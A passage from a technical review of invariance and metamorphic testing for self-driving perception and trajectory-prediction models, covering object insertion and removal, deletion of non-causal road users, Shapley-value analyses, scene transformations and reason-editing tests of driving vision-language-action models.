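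Some of the fall may come from missing the new cars. Gao and colleagues also counted errors against the KITTI labels plus the new car's known position, rather than against the model's output before the insertion. If the model had already missed a distant car, that miss would count again. An invariance test would count a miss only if the model had found the object before the insertion.

Retraining on some of the generated scenes raised the average precision on the rest from 69.1 to 86.2. It is unclear how much of this gain would carry over to real traffic, because the cars in both sets of scenes were rendered in the same way. A model could have improved partly by learning what those cars look like.

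### Views from several vehicles

In cooperative perception, vehicles exchange sensor data or detections by radio, so one can get information about a pedestrian who is visible only to another. *Generate Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (Guo, Gao and colleagues, 2025) extends object insertion to this setting with a tool called V2XGen, which can also remove, move, turn or slightly resize objects. V2XGen uses the same relation for insertion as MultiTest. For removal, the relation is O′ = O \ {o}, so the model should stop reporting the removed object and keep reporting all the others.

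The vehicles' views must also agree in V2XGen, which places each new car at one point on a common map and calculates where that point lies for each vehicle. The point must be on the road in every view, the new car must not collide with anything, and more than 10% of the car must be visible to at least one cooperating vehicle. The tool then simulates each vehicle's lidar separately. When it removes an object, it fills the gap with simulated road surface and models of any labelled objects that had been partly hidden.

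Guo and colleagues tested six lidar systems on scenes from V2V4Real, a dataset recorded by vehicles driving together. One system combined raw data, one combined finished detections, and four combined the numerical features their networks compute in between. V2XGen altered the scenes and kept the 15% that scored highest for missed objects distant or partly hidden from the main vehicle. Guo and colleagues also kept a random 15% for comparison.

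| Measure, range across the six systems | Scenes kept by search | Scenes kept at random |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate for partly hidden objects | 31–45% | 17–28% |
| Error rate for objects beyond 50 metres | 25–38% | 13–27% |
| Average precision | 45.2–53.6 | 54.9–64.0 |

Average precision ranged from 55.1 to 64.9 on the original scenes, and each system scored only 0.2 to 1.8 points lower on the randomly kept scenes. The two sets of scenes do not correspond exactly, but the comparison suggests that adding or removing a few objects made little difference on average, and that most of the large fall came from selecting the worst cases.

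A small average difference does not establish invariance, because losses in some scenes can cancel out gains in others. Measuring how often an object vanished would require comparing each altered scene with its source. Guo and colleagues define relations for this comparison, but they report errors measured against labels, as MultiTest does.

Retraining on V2XGen's scenes raised average precision on the original scenes by 6.4% on average, which is better evidence of a real improvement than a gain on generated tests. However, the study compared the retrained systems with the same systems before retraining, not with systems given the same amount of extra training on unaltered data. Guo and colleagues also warn of positioning errors in V2V4Real. If two vehicles' position estimates are inconsistent, their views of the same car do not line up, regardless of what the tester inserts.

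### Bird's-eye-view and occupancy models

Some newer perception models work on a grid. A bird's-eye-view model converts the sensor data into a map seen from above before detecting objects. An occupancy model divides the surrounding space into small blocks and estimates whether each one is occupied, so it can represent obstacles that fit no category, such as a fallen branch.

Researchers have begun to test bird's-eye-view models. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey of how test conditions differ from real driving, covers 40 studies of camera perception and 17 of lidar perception. The systems it lists include bird's-eye-view detectors and feature extractors for cameras, and one feature extractor that combines lidar and camera data. The counts do not show how often researchers have tested these models for invariance, because the survey is not specifically about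 that property.

The relations for object lists also apply to a bird's-eye-view model that outputs a list of boxes. An occupancy model needs a different distance. One option is to exclude the blocks that the inserted object fills or hides and measure the share of the rest that change between filled and empty.

Allowing a small share of squares to change can hide a serious error. A flat grid covering 80 by 80 metres with squares 0.4 metres wide has 40,000 squares, and a pedestrian fills about four of them. A tolerance of 0.1% allows 40 squares to change, enough for ten pedestrians to vanish. It is safer to group neighbouring filled squares into objects and require inclusion, meaning that every object found before the input is changed is still found afterwards.

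### Kinds of fault

MultiTest's results give the clearest breakdown of detection faults. Gao and colleagues count an object as missed if no reported box touches it, and a box as a phantom if it touches no real object. A box is badly placed if it touches a real object but has an IoU of 0.5 or less. The table shows the average number of each fault per system in scenes generated from the 200 originals. Four systems produced 3D boxes and four produced 2D boxes.

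| Fault | 3D, random placement | 3D, guided search | 2D, random placement | 2D, guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed objects | 72 | 108 | 56 | 80 |
| Phantoms | 45 | 50 | 1 | 2 |
| Badly placed boxes | 35 | 36 | 34 | 45 |

Missed objects were the most common fault in every column. The search made them even more common, partly because its score gives them twice the weight of either other fault. Wang and Su checked by hand about 800 of the failures MetaOD reported and found only missed objects and phantoms, with no wrong labels or badly drawn boxes.

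Phantoms can make a vehicle brake hard for no reason. They were common in three-dimensional detection and almost absent in two-dimensional detection, but the difference may be due more to how phantoms are defined than to the models. Gao and colleagues suggest that KITTI's images are so small compared with the area the lidar covers that a false box in an image will usually touch a real object, and so not count as a phantom.

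How serious a misplaced box is depends on where it ends up. *Safety-Critical Oracles for Metamorphic Testing* (Speth, Trien and colleagues, 2025) tests lidar detectors with a check called "shift out of ego lane", rather than relying on IoU alone. The ego lane is the one the vehicle itself is driving in. If the detector wrongly places a car ahead in the next lane, that car may no longer seem to be in the way. The check left 342 safety-critical failures, few enough for testers to examine each by hand.

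All three faults can arise because a model depends on an object's surroundings as well as the object itself. MetaOD caused more failures when it pasted objects close to existing ones, and Wang and Su think the pasted object disturbs the image regions or grid cells that the detector uses to recognise nearby objects. Some dependence on surroundings is useful, because a blurred upright shape is more likely to be a person on a zebra crossing than on a roof. The dependence becomes a fault when a car in plain view disappears from the output because another car has appeared beside it.

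### When the new object hides another

An inserted object can also hide an existing one. Suppose a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall is standing 20 metres ahead of the autonomous vehicle, and a tester inserts a car between them. The car's roof is 1.5 metres high, and its far edge is 10 metres from the lidar, which sits 1.8 metres above the road. A laser beam that just clears the far edge has dropped 0.3 metres by that point. It drops another 0.3 metres over the next 10 metres and reaches the pedestrian at a height of 1.2 metres, so the car hides the lower 71% of her from the lidar.

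A camera behind the windscreen, 1.4 metres above the road, is lower than the same roof, so the roof's near edge limits its view. A line of sight that just clears that edge rises 0.1 metres in the first 8 metres and reaches the pedestrian 1.65 metres above the road, so the car hides 97% of her. MultiTest excludes an original object from the evaluation if the insertion hides more than 90% of it. That limit would exclude her from the evaluation of a camera model but not of a lidar model.

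Equality is too strict here. If the new car were a tall van that completely hid the pedestrian, a single-frame detector could report her only by guessing. A better relation is V ∪ {o} ⊆ O′, where V is the set of original objects that remain sufficiently visible. It requires the detector to find those objects and the new one, but doesn't constrain what else it reports. Testers have to set the visibility threshold in advance, because otherwise they could excuse a missed original object by raising the threshold afterwards.

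The lidar case, in which the inserted car hides 71% of the pedestrian, is harder to judge. Missing her is a weakness in the detector, because her head and shoulders are still in view and a human driver might well notice them. But the miss does not violate invariance, because the inserted car removed most of the evidence for her and so was a relevant change. In cooperative perception, the combined system should still report her if another vehicle has a clear view of her.

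Removing an object can reveal others that it was hiding. If a parked van was hiding a cyclist, a real scene without the van would show the cyclist, and a good detector would report a new object. Requiring O \ {o} = O′ would wrongly count the cyclist as a phantom, whereas requiring only O \ {o} ⊆ O′ allows the new detection. V2XGen mostly avoids this problem because it fills the gap only with road surface and labelled objects, so a cyclist without a label never appears. But it also replaces a partly hidden real car with a model of the same size. If the detector then misses that car, the cause may be the replacement rather than the van's removal.

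## Road users who should not affect a forecast

Pasting a car into a camera image requires getting the lighting and depth right and hiding whatever the car would block from view. A prediction model is easier to test because its input is usually a map and a set of tracks rather than images, with each track listing one road user's position, speed and heading at regular time steps. To remove a parked van, the tester only has to delete its track.

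Deleting a road user can leave evidence of it in the other tracks, which stay as recorded. For example, a cyclist who swung out to pass a van still swings out after the van is deleted. The test works best when nobody in the scene was reacting to the deleted road user.

### The CausalAgents benchmark

Roelofs, Sun and colleagues at Google and Waymo built the benchmark that much of the later work on this question uses (*Causal Agents*, 2022). A non-causal agent is a road user whose removal would not change how the target vehicle drives. The forecast for that vehicle should be the same with and without the agent, so this is an invariance property like those for detectors.

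Roelofs and colleagues relied on human judgement to decide which road users mattered, because a recorded scene cannot be rerun with one of them missing. Labellers watched 20-second recordings from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large public collection of driving tracks, and marked every car, cyclist or pedestrian whose presence would influence a human driver in any way. Five people labelled each scene, and a road user marked by any of them counted as causal. Labellers were told to mark a road user when in doubt, because keeping someone irrelevant would only make the test milder, while deleting someone who mattered would spoil it.

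All five labellers agreed on most of the causal agents, but only one labeller marked 24% of them. The labels concern only the recording vehicle, because the labellers had only its camera and lidar data to judge from. The models therefore had to forecast that vehicle's path.

Even under this cautious rule, only 13% of the road users in a scene were causal on average. Their mean distance from the vehicle was 28 metres, compared with 49 metres for all road users. Cyclists were more likely to be causal than cars or pedestrians, perhaps because many cars were parked and many pedestrians were on the pavement.

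Roelofs and colleagues made four altered versions of each scene:

- RemoveNoncausal deletes every non-causal agent.
- RemoveNoncausalEqual deletes a random selection of non-causal agents, as many as there are causal agents in the scene.
- RemoveStatic deletes every road user that stays within 0.1 metres of the same spot, causal or not.
- RemoveCausal deletes every causal agent. The right forecast may change here, so this version checks that the models respond to other traffic at all.

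The tests covered three families of model, MultiPath++, SceneTransformer and Wayformer. Some versions were trained to forecast only the recording vehicle, and those marked "All" in the table were trained to forecast every road user. A "joint" version forecasts the road users together, and a "marginal" one forecasts each separately. Each model output six paths and was scored by minADE, the error of the best path. The mean per-scene change is the average, over all scenes, of |minADE after deletion − minADE before|. The table gives the results for RemoveNoncausal.

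| Model | Mean minADE before (metres) | Mean minADE after (metres) | Mean per-scene change (metres) | Change as a share of the original error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 | 0.395 | 0.141 | 37.5% |
| SceneTransformer, marginal | 0.250 | 0.265 | 0.067 | 26.8% |
| Wayformer | 0.393 | 0.406 | 0.101 | 25.7% |
| MultiPath++, All | 0.900 | 0.945 | 0.226 | 25.1% |
| SceneTransformer, All, joint | 0.493 | 0.504 | 0.170 | 34.5% |
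| SceneTransformer, All, marginal | 0.305 | 0.328 | 0.081 | 26.6% |

### Changes that cancel in the mean

Deleting every non-causal agent changed MultiPath++'s error by an average of 0.141 metres per scene, counting increases and decreases alike. The mean error rose by only 0.019 metres, or 5%, because the forecast moved closer to the recorded path in 43% of scenes, which offset most of the increases elsewhere. Comparing only the mean errors before and after deletion would therefore understate how much irrelevant traffic affects the model.

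The improvements offset about three quarters of the worsening, which can be calculated from the two figures. Let W be the total worsening and B the total improvement, each divided by the number of scenes. Then W − B = 0.019 and W + B = 0.141, so W = 0.080 and B = 0.061.

A forecast that improves when non-causal agents are removed violates the property as much as one that gets worse. In one scene, the vehicle drove straight on, but none of SceneTransformer's predicted paths did. With the non-causal agents removed, the model included that path. The original forecast had therefore depended on road users who made no difference to the driver.

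Even the per-scene change may understate how far the forecasts moved. If the best path jumps from 1 metre left of the recorded one to 1 metre right of it, minADE stays the same. Roelofs and colleagues therefore also compared the two sets of six paths directly, by drawing them on a grid of half-metre squares and calculating the IoU of the squares that each set crossed. This comparison needs no recorded path, but it ignores speeds and probabilities, so it would miss a path whose probability fell from 60% to 1%. By this measure, RemoveNoncausalEqual changed the forecasts much less than RemoveCausal or RemoveNoncausal did.

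In most scenes the change was less than 0.1 metres, but in some it was more than 1 metre and in a few it was as much as 8. A tester could set the tolerance at 1 metre and report the violation rate to show how common larger changes are.

The next table compares the four deletions.

| Deletion | Mean per-scene change, average of six models (metres) | Scenes in which MultiPath++ improved |
|---|---|---|
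| RemoveCausal | 0.145 | 42.7% |
| RemoveNoncausal | 0.131 | 43.0% |
| RemoveStatic | 0.089 | 51.0% |
| RemoveNoncausalEqual | 0.051 | 49.6% |

Deleting all the non-causal agents had almost as much effect as deleting all the causal ones, but there were nearly seven times as many non-causal agents. When the numbers were equal, deleting non-causal agents had about a third of the effect of deleting causal ones. The models therefore distinguished relevant from irrelevant traffic, though far from completely.

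### Possible causes and changes to training

Roelofs and colleagues offer several hypotheses to explain the sensitivity. One is overfitting, in which a model learns accidental patterns in its training data, such as the number of cars in a distant car park. They trained one copy of MultiPath++ well past the point where its error on new scenes began to rise. When they removed the non-causal agents from an example scene, this copy forecast that the vehicle would slow down for no reason, which it had not done earlier in training.

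Sparse scenes may also be unlike anything in the training data. Deleting 87% of the road users from a busy street leaves it unusually empty, and the models were more sensitive to deletions that removed a larger share. The models may also infer the road layout from parked cars, even though they receive a detailed map. After one deletion, MultiPath++ forecast right turns in the middle of a straight road. Finally, a model limited to six output paths can cover only some manoeuvres, and some of the largest changes occurred when a deletion altered which ones it covered.

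If sparse scenes are the problem, training on more of them should help. Roelofs and colleagues retrained the version of MultiPath++ that forecasts every road user, deleting surrounding road users at random with a probability of 0.1. The mean per-scene change fell from 0.226 to 0.209 metres, but the error on unaltered scenes rose from 0.900 to 0.948. Deleting only stationary road users reduced the change to 0.183 metres and the error to 0.819, and required no human labels.

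In a separate experiment on the version that forecasts only the recording vehicle, they also used the human labels to delete non-causal agents during training. This reduced the change from 0.150 to 0.138 metres and the error from 0.395 to 0.373. The change only fell from 38% to 37% of the error, so most of the reduction came from the model being more accurate overall. Training on the full dataset instead of 10% of it had a larger effect, cutting the change from 0.448 to 0.226 metres, and from 37% to 25% of the error.

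Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues (2024), in *Curb Your Attention*, changed the model instead. Their model, CRiTIC, uses a separate network to estimate from past motion which road users influence which others, and suppresses information from the rest. Training penalises the network for finding too many such links, so it has to keep the most useful ones. They report up to 54% better robustness to non-causal changes without a significant loss of accuracy. A predictor that ignored all other road users would also pass every deletion test, so this gain is useful only if the model still responds to the traffic that matters.

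It is harder to say how newer models compare. In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) used the same labels to test AutoBot, SceneTransformer, Wayformer and MTR. They set aside the 15% of scenes with the most non-causal agents, trained the models on other scenes, and tested them on the reserved scenes with the non-causal agents deleted. Final displacement error was 21% to 27% higher than on ordinary scenes.

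Deletion explains only part of that rise, because the reserved scenes were already unusual. Deletion cannot affect a simple baseline that receives neither the map nor the other road users, yet that baseline's error rose by 12%. To separate the two effects, a tester would run each model on the reserved scenes before and after the deletion.

### Judged one at a time, removed together

Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, object that the labels describe road users one at a time, while the test removes them in groups. Suppose two pedestrians stand side by side in the vehicle's lane. Removing either one would not change what the driver does, because the driver would still have to stop for the other, so each is non-causal on a strict reading. If both disappear, the driver can go, and a good forecast should change. Roelofs and colleagues use the same example to criticise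 software that ranks road users by removing them one at a time.

Indirect effects cause a related problem. Roelofs and colleagues expected labellers to mark only the nearest car when the vehicle is following a queue of five. But when the car at the front brakes, the others soon will too. RemoveNoncausal may delete the four cars farther ahead, and with them the evidence that the nearest car is about to stop.

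Rahimi and colleagues tested the group effect in simulated crowds, where they could remove any pedestrian and rerun the scene. Removing more than two neighbours who were each non-causal on their own often changed the simulated pedestrian's path. They also tested prediction models by removing one neighbour at a time and comparing the predicted effect with the simulated one. The average error was 0.024 to 0.049 for non-causal neighbours and 0.330 to 0.723 for those with a direct effect. They conclude that recent models are already partly robust to irrelevant road users.

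This comparison is too favourable to the models. A neighbour counted as non-causal only if its true effect was below 0.02, so a model that ignored everyone would have an error below 0.02 for non-causal neighbours and a large error for the others. The simulated crowds also differ greatly from Waymo's streets, where 87% of road users were non-causal. A typical simulated scene had 13 pedestrians, of whom only about one was non-causal. Rahimi and colleagues acknowledge that limiting each pedestrian's field of view may have produced unnatural paths.

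The objection shows that some of the changes Roelofs and colleagues measured could be correct responses, but the results for RemoveNoncausalEqual show that it does not explain all of them. In a scene with 5 causal and 35 non-causal agents, where two of the non-causal agents matter only as a pair, RemoveNoncausal always deletes both. RemoveNoncausalEqual deletes 5 of the 35 at random, so the chance that it deletes both is (5 × 4) / (35 × 34), or under 2%. Yet the mean per-scene change for MultiPath++ under RemoveNoncausalEqual was still 0.062 metres, or 16% of its error. Across all the models, the change was 8% to 16% of the error.

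The direction of the changes is further evidence that some of them are model errors. The recorded driver was responding to everyone present, so if a deleted group had influenced her, a good forecast without that group should usually move away from her recorded path. Such influence cannot easily explain the 43% of scenes in which MultiPath++'s forecast moved closer to that path, and it cannot justify forecasting a right turn where there is no junction.

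The labelling rule probably kept many groups intact as well. If five cautious labellers were asked whether two pedestrians in the lane would influence a driver, at least one would surely mark both. The finding still holds despite the objection, but the 37.5% for MultiPath++ is an upper estimate of unjustified sensitivity by this measure, and nobody knows how much to subtract.

Another reason for caution is that a road user can help predict a driver's behavior without affecting it. If cars in the next lane stop at a red light, they do not affect a driver who can see the light herself. But for a model with no data on the light, the stopped cars are evidence that it is red, and deleting them could reasonably change the forecast. Roelofs and colleagues gave their models the map and the state of the traffic lights, so this is a weaker justification for changed forecasts in their test than it would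 be for a model with poorer inputs.

### Helpful and harmful neighbours

A study of single road users avoids part of the dispute about groups. Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, measured how much each neighbour improves or worsens a forecast, using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among those who contributed to it. For a set of neighbours S, let v(S) be the model's error when it receives only the tracks of those neighbours and of the target. The Shapley value of neighbour i is the average of

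v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

over every order in which the neighbours could be added, where S is the set added before i. A negative value means that the neighbour reduced the error.

Suppose the error is 21 with no neighbours, 19 with only A, 22 with only B, and 20.5 with both. Adding A changes the error by −2 if A comes first and by −1.5 if B is already there, so A's value is the average, −1.75. Adding B changes it by +1 if B comes first and by +1.5 if A is already there, so B's value is +1.25. Together they change the error by only −0.5 because B's increase offsets most of A's reduction, so the total understates how much each neighbour affects the error.

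With 24 neighbours there are almost 17 million possible sets, so Jost and colleagues sampled orders at random. They mainly measured error by the negative log-likelihood, which is low when the model gave the recorded path a high probability. They call neighbours with negative values, which reduce the error, super agents, and neighbours that increase it confounding agents.

The insertion test starts with no neighbours and adds them one by one, from the most helpful to the most harmful. The average displacement error falls at first and then rises. The table gives its value at the start, at the lowest point and at the end. The rows differ in dataset and number of paths, so the errors are comparable only within a row.

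| Model and dataset | No neighbours (metres) | Super agents only (metres) | All neighbours (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet, nuScenes | 1.116 | 0.961 | 1.053 |
| LAformer, nuScenes | 1.024 | 0.882 | 0.948 |
| MTR, Waymo | 0.893 | 0.695 | 0.700 |
| EDA, Waymo | 0.841 | 0.667 | 0.673 |

For QEANet, the super agents reduced the error by 0.155 metres and the other agents increased it by 0.092 metres. For MTR and EDA, the other agents barely increased the error. Jost and colleagues write that helpful and harmful contributions nearly cancel, but this fits the nuScenes models much better than the Waymo ones.

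The rise at the end is also partly due to the method, which uses the recorded path to pick the neighbours that helped in a scene, then measures the error on that same scene. Even if every neighbour's effect were random, removing those that happened to increase the error would lower it. Checking whether the same neighbours help each time gives stronger evidence.

Jost and colleagues did this for QEANet in two ways. They first ran one trained model five times with different random numbers. The same neighbours helped or harmed the forecast nearly every time, so the effects were not noise in the output. They then trained the model five times on the same data from different random starting points. Whether a given neighbour helped or harmed varied between these copies almost as much as it would by chance. If help and harm were equally likely and independent for each copy, a given neighbour would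 help all five in only 1 of 32 cases.

By MTR's values, agents that humans had labeled causal were only slightly more likely than chance to improve the forecast, and the five copies agreed on non-causal agents no more than chance would predict. A scene that passes with one copy may therefore fail with another, even if their average error is the same, so testers have to repeat the deletion tests after every round of training.

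As a remedy, Jost and colleagues added a conditional information bottleneck, a module that compresses what the model receives about its neighbours. During training it minimises

−I(Y; T | X₂) + β I(X₁; T | X₂),

where X₁ is the information about the neighbours, X₂ is the target's own past motion, T is the compressed version of X₁ and Y is the target's future path. I(A; B | C) measures how much A reveals about B to someone who already knows C. The first term rewards keeping whatever helps to forecast the path, and the second charges for everything kept, at a price β. The module needs no labels.

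The next table shows how much the error changed, as a share of the original error, when Jost and colleagues deleted causal or non-causal agents. The ± figures are the spread between training runs.

| Model | Causal agents deleted | Non-causal agents deleted |
|---|---|---|
| MTR | 61.7% ± 6.3 | 12.7% ± 1.7 |
| MTR with bottleneck | 58.1% ± 1.0 | 11.6% ± 0.3 |
| EDA | 72.7% ± 1.5 | 17.0% ± 0.4 |
| EDA with bottleneck | 65.6% ± 4.7 | 14.8% ± 0.7 |

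Without the bottleneck, deleting causal agents had four to five times the effect of deleting non-causal ones. In the 2022 study the two effects were nearly equal, so these newer models seem more selective, although the comparison is rough because the training data differed.

The bottleneck reduced both effects by similar proportions. Jost and colleagues count both reductions as gains in robustness, but a forecast should change when a causal agent disappears. The bottleneck seems to reduce the influence of all neighbours, not just the irrelevant ones, and Jost and colleagues agree that it does not help the model distinguish between relevant and irrelevant neighbours. For MTR, the fall from 12.7% to 11.6% is also smaller than the spread between training runs.

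The results were better for noise. When Jost and colleagues added random errors to the input tracks, the bottleneck reduced LAformer's change in error from 2.06% to 0.71% at the higher noise level, but QEANet's only from 1.48% to 1.33%. On unaltered scenes, MTR, EDA and QEANet became slightly more accurate, while LAformer's displacement error rose from 0.948 to 0.985 metres.

### Shifting, turning and mirroring a scene

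Testers can also keep every road user and move the whole scene. If they shift all the tracks and the map 100 metres east, the forecast should also shift 100 metres east. For any such change g, the property is M(g(x)) = g(M(x)). The tester can undo g on the new forecast and compare the result with the original forecast, as in an ordinary invariance test.

Suppose a model forecasts that a car will travel 12 metres north. The tester turns the scene 90 degrees clockwise, so the forecast should now be 12 metres east. If the model instead forecasts 11 metres east and 3 metres south, turning that forecast back gives 11 metres north and 3 metres east, which is about 3.2 metres from the original forecast.

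Some models pass these tests by design. MultiPath++ and Wayformer express every position relative to the target vehicle, so shifting or turning the scene leaves their input unchanged apart from rounding. Passing is therefore not evidence of what such a model has learned. SceneTransformer uses one set of coordinates for the whole scene and has no such guarantee. Roelofs and colleagues found it more sensitive than Wayformer to the deletion of distant road users, and suspect that large coordinate values are the cause.

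Mirroring needs more care, because it puts American traffic on the left side of the road. A model trained only in the United States could reasonably forecast something different in a mirrored scene. The property is easier to defend for pedestrians in an open space.

### Forecasts with many possible paths

When a model samples its forecasts at random, the tolerance must allow for the ordinary spread between runs. *Evaluating Human Trajectory Prediction with Metamorphic Testing* (Spieker, Belmecheri and colleagues, 2024) measures that spread by comparing whole sets of paths.

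The Wasserstein distance measures the difference between two sets of forecast paths. It pairs each path in one set with exactly one path in the other, choosing the pairs that make the average distance between partners as small as possible. For example, a model might forecast two paths for a pedestrian walking towards a lamp post, one passing a metre to the left of the post and the other a metre to the right. If both paths run straight into the post after an alteration, the average path is unchanged, but each path is a metre from its partner, so the Wasserstein distance is 1 metre.

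Spieker and colleagues tested YNet, which forecasts pedestrians' paths from their past motion and a map of the surroundings. They took scenes from the Stanford Drone Dataset, filmed from above on a university campus, and either mirrored each scene vertically or horizontally or rescaled it before giving it to the model.

1. Run the model eight times on the source case, with 20 paths each time.
2. Calculate the Wasserstein distance between every pair of runs, which gives 28 distances, and find their mean and standard deviation.
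3. Alter the scene and run the model once on the follow-up case.
4. Apply the same alteration to the eight original sets of paths, and measure the distance from each to the follow-up set.
5. Count a violation whenever that distance is so far from the mean in step 2 that ordinary variation would produce it at most 5% of the time.

If runs on the source case are 1.0 metre apart on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, a follow-up distance of 1.5 metres is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean and counts as a violation.

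The table gives the share of comparisons that were violations. The last two columns are for 4.8-second forecasts and instead measure error against the recorded path. In those columns, a violation is an unusual change in the average displacement error, either of all 20 paths or of the best one.

| Alteration | Wasserstein, 4.8 seconds | Wasserstein, 30 seconds | Error of all paths | Error of best path |
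|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical mirroring | 61.0% | 33.6% | 65.2% | 27.0% |
| Horizontal mirroring | 61.9% | 33.6% | 64.6% | 26.1% |
| Rescaling | 71.1% | 44.1% | 75.6% | 36.1% |

If the alterations made no difference, only about 5% of comparisons should be violations, so YNet clearly broke all three relations. The Wasserstein test detected violations about as often as the error of all 20 paths did, and it doesn't need a recording. For mirroring, the error of the best path alone detected fewer than half as many violations, because it ignores the other 19 paths.

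These rates do not show how large the changes were. A model whose runs are nearly identical can fail because of a shift of a few centimetres, while one whose paths are widely scattered can pass despite a shift of several metres. This may be why the rate was lower for 30-second forecasts, in which the paths have longer to spread out. A tester should therefore also set a limit in metres, or a model could pass more often just by predicting more scattered paths.

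Rescaling is the least convincing of the three relations. YNet normally works at a scale of 0.25, and the test used 0.2 and 0.3. If the vehicle's software always supplies the same scale, a failure at a different scale may never matter on the road.

Spieker and colleagues tested only one model and did not add or remove road users, but their method would also suit deletion tests. A tester could run a model several times on the full scene, delete the non-causal agents, run it again, and check whether the whole set of forecasts changes more than it does between runs on the full scene.

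## Changes that must affect the output

Suppose a prediction model forecasts that every car will continue straight at its current speed, whatever else is in the scene. A tester can delete parked vans, mirror the map or rotate the whole scene by 90 degrees, and the model will pass every time. Its average error may be fairly low on straight roads, but it will never forecast that a car will brake for a pedestrian.

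The extreme case is a model that always gives the same output. The distance between its outputs on any two inputs is zero, so its violation rate on every invariance test is 0%, however small the tolerance. A low violation rate is therefore good news only if the model also responds to changes that matter, and each invariance property needs a matching requirement of that kind. If T is an irrelevant change and R a relevant one, the pair is

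d(M(x), M(T(x))) ≤ ε and d(M(x), M(R(x))) ≥ δ, with δ larger than ε.

The constant model satisfies the first condition and fails the second. A model that outputs random paths does the opposite.

T and R should be the same kind of change. If the invariance test deletes a van parked in a side street, the matching test should delete a van that has stopped in the target car's lane. Turning a traffic light red would be a poor match, because a model could pass that test by responding to lights while ignoring every other road user.

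### Altering the background and removing the object

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Deep Learning Models for Image Analysis Using Object-Relevant Metamorphic Relations*, proposed such a pair for image models. They were concerned about models that get the right answer from the wrong part of the picture, and cite a classifier that labelled any image with a bright background as a wolf. Their relations are:

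- If the tester alters the background and keeps the object, the result should stay similar.
- If the tester removes the object and keeps the background, the result should become dissimilar.

A tester might replace the buildings behind a cyclist with trees, and the detector should still find her. If the tester then removes the cyclist, the detector should stop reporting her.

Tian and colleagues used 25 ways to alter the background, such as moving the object into another photograph, and 13 ways to remove the object, mostly by painting over it. They combined the results into a score between 0 and 1. A model scores higher if it keeps its answer when the background changes and no longer gives that answer when the object is removed, with each counting for half of the score.

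The score is the average of two halves, and a score of 0.5 or less counted as low. A constant classifier gets 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it scores exactly 0.5. A classifier that gets 0.95 and 0.15 scores 0.55, which is above the limit, although removing the object barely affected its answer. Setting a separate limit for each half is safer.

Tian and colleagues tested ten image classifiers and ten object detectors on public collections of general photographs. Of the classifiers' correct answers, 5.3% to 6.7% had high confidence but a low score. Of the objects that the detectors located well, 8.5% to 29.1% had a low score.

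Not all of these answers were due to the background. Five students looked at a sample of one classifier's low-scoring answers, with a visualisation of the image regions that influenced each. At least four students judged the answer problematic in 53.8% of cases with scores below 0.1, but in only 5.6% of cases with scores between 0.4 and 0.5. Painting over an object can also leave its outline. If a detector still reports a car at a grey, car-shaped patch, it may be relying on the shape rather than the surrounding road.

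### Predictors that made little use of their neighbours

A prediction model can fail in a similar way, by forecasting each road user's path from that road user's past alone. In *You Mostly Walk Alone*, Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) tested for this with Shapley values, which Jost and colleagues later applied to newer models. For each scene, they found the neighbour that most improved the forecast, then averaged these neighbours' contributions over all scenes. They then added a dummy neighbour, copied from another scene or another time, who could not have influenced the road user whose path was being forecast.

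On nuScenes and two collections of pedestrian and campus traffic (ETH-UCY and the Stanford Drone Dataset), the most helpful real neighbour in each scene contributed almost nothing, and the dummy contributed nearly the same amount. Scoring only the most helpful real neighbour favoured the real neighbours in this comparison.

Makansi and colleagues ran the same analysis on recordings of professional basketball, where players constantly react to one another. The table gives the error of the best forecast path with and without neighbours. Trajectron++Edge is their variant of Trajectron++ with a separate link to each neighbour. Units differ between datasets, so errors are comparable only within a row.

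| Model and dataset | With neighbours | Without neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, ETH-UCY | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| PECNet, Stanford Drone Dataset | 9.29 | 9.28 |
| Trajectron++, nuScenes | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Trajectron++Edge, nuScenes | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| PECNet, basketball | 7.95 | 9.78 |
| Trajectron++, basketball | 4.86 | 6.62 |
| Trajectron++Edge, basketball | 4.78 | 7.49 |

The basketball results show that the method can detect the use of neighbours and that these designs can learn to use them, though they mostly had not done so on the traffic data. A deletion test scored by average error would have made Trajectron++ look almost perfectly robust on nuScenes because, like the straight-line model, it made little or no use of neighbours.

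A model's average error can look the same with and without neighbours even if they matter in some scenes. If a neighbour reduces the error by 0.4 metres in only one scene out of 100, the mean falls by 0.004 metres, which can disappear when rounded to two decimals. Makansi and colleagues also point out that a small Shapley value can mean either that the neighbour did not influence the target, or that it did and the model failed to learn this. Only the second is a fault, so a tester should use scenes in which the influence is certain, such as a car stopped directly ahead, instead of averaging over a whole dataset.

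Newer predictors respond to neighbouring road users, but inconsistently. Jost and colleagues found that neighbours that improve the predictions of one trained copy of a model may worsen those of another. Such a model can pass a test that requires only some change in its output.

### Editing a model's written reason

If a VLA driving model's written reason explains its driving, changing the reason's meaning should change the path. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this on the models AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5. They used 799 scenes from DriveLM, which adds language annotations to nuScenes, and 349 events from PhysicalAI-AV, an NVIDIA driving dataset.

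1. They ran the model on a scene and saved the reason it wrote.
2. They fed this reason back to the model unedited and recorded the path, as a baseline.
3. They fed in an edited reason, with the same images, motion history and random seed, and measured the average distance between the new path and the baseline.
4. They did the same with a paraphrase, which kept the meaning but changed the wording.
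5. They subtracted the paraphrase's distance from the edit's distance.

If an edit that changes the meaning moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 metres, the effect of the changed meaning is 0.6 metres. Without the paraphrase, a tester could wrongly attribute the full 0.9 metres to the change in meaning, when part of it came from the change in wording.

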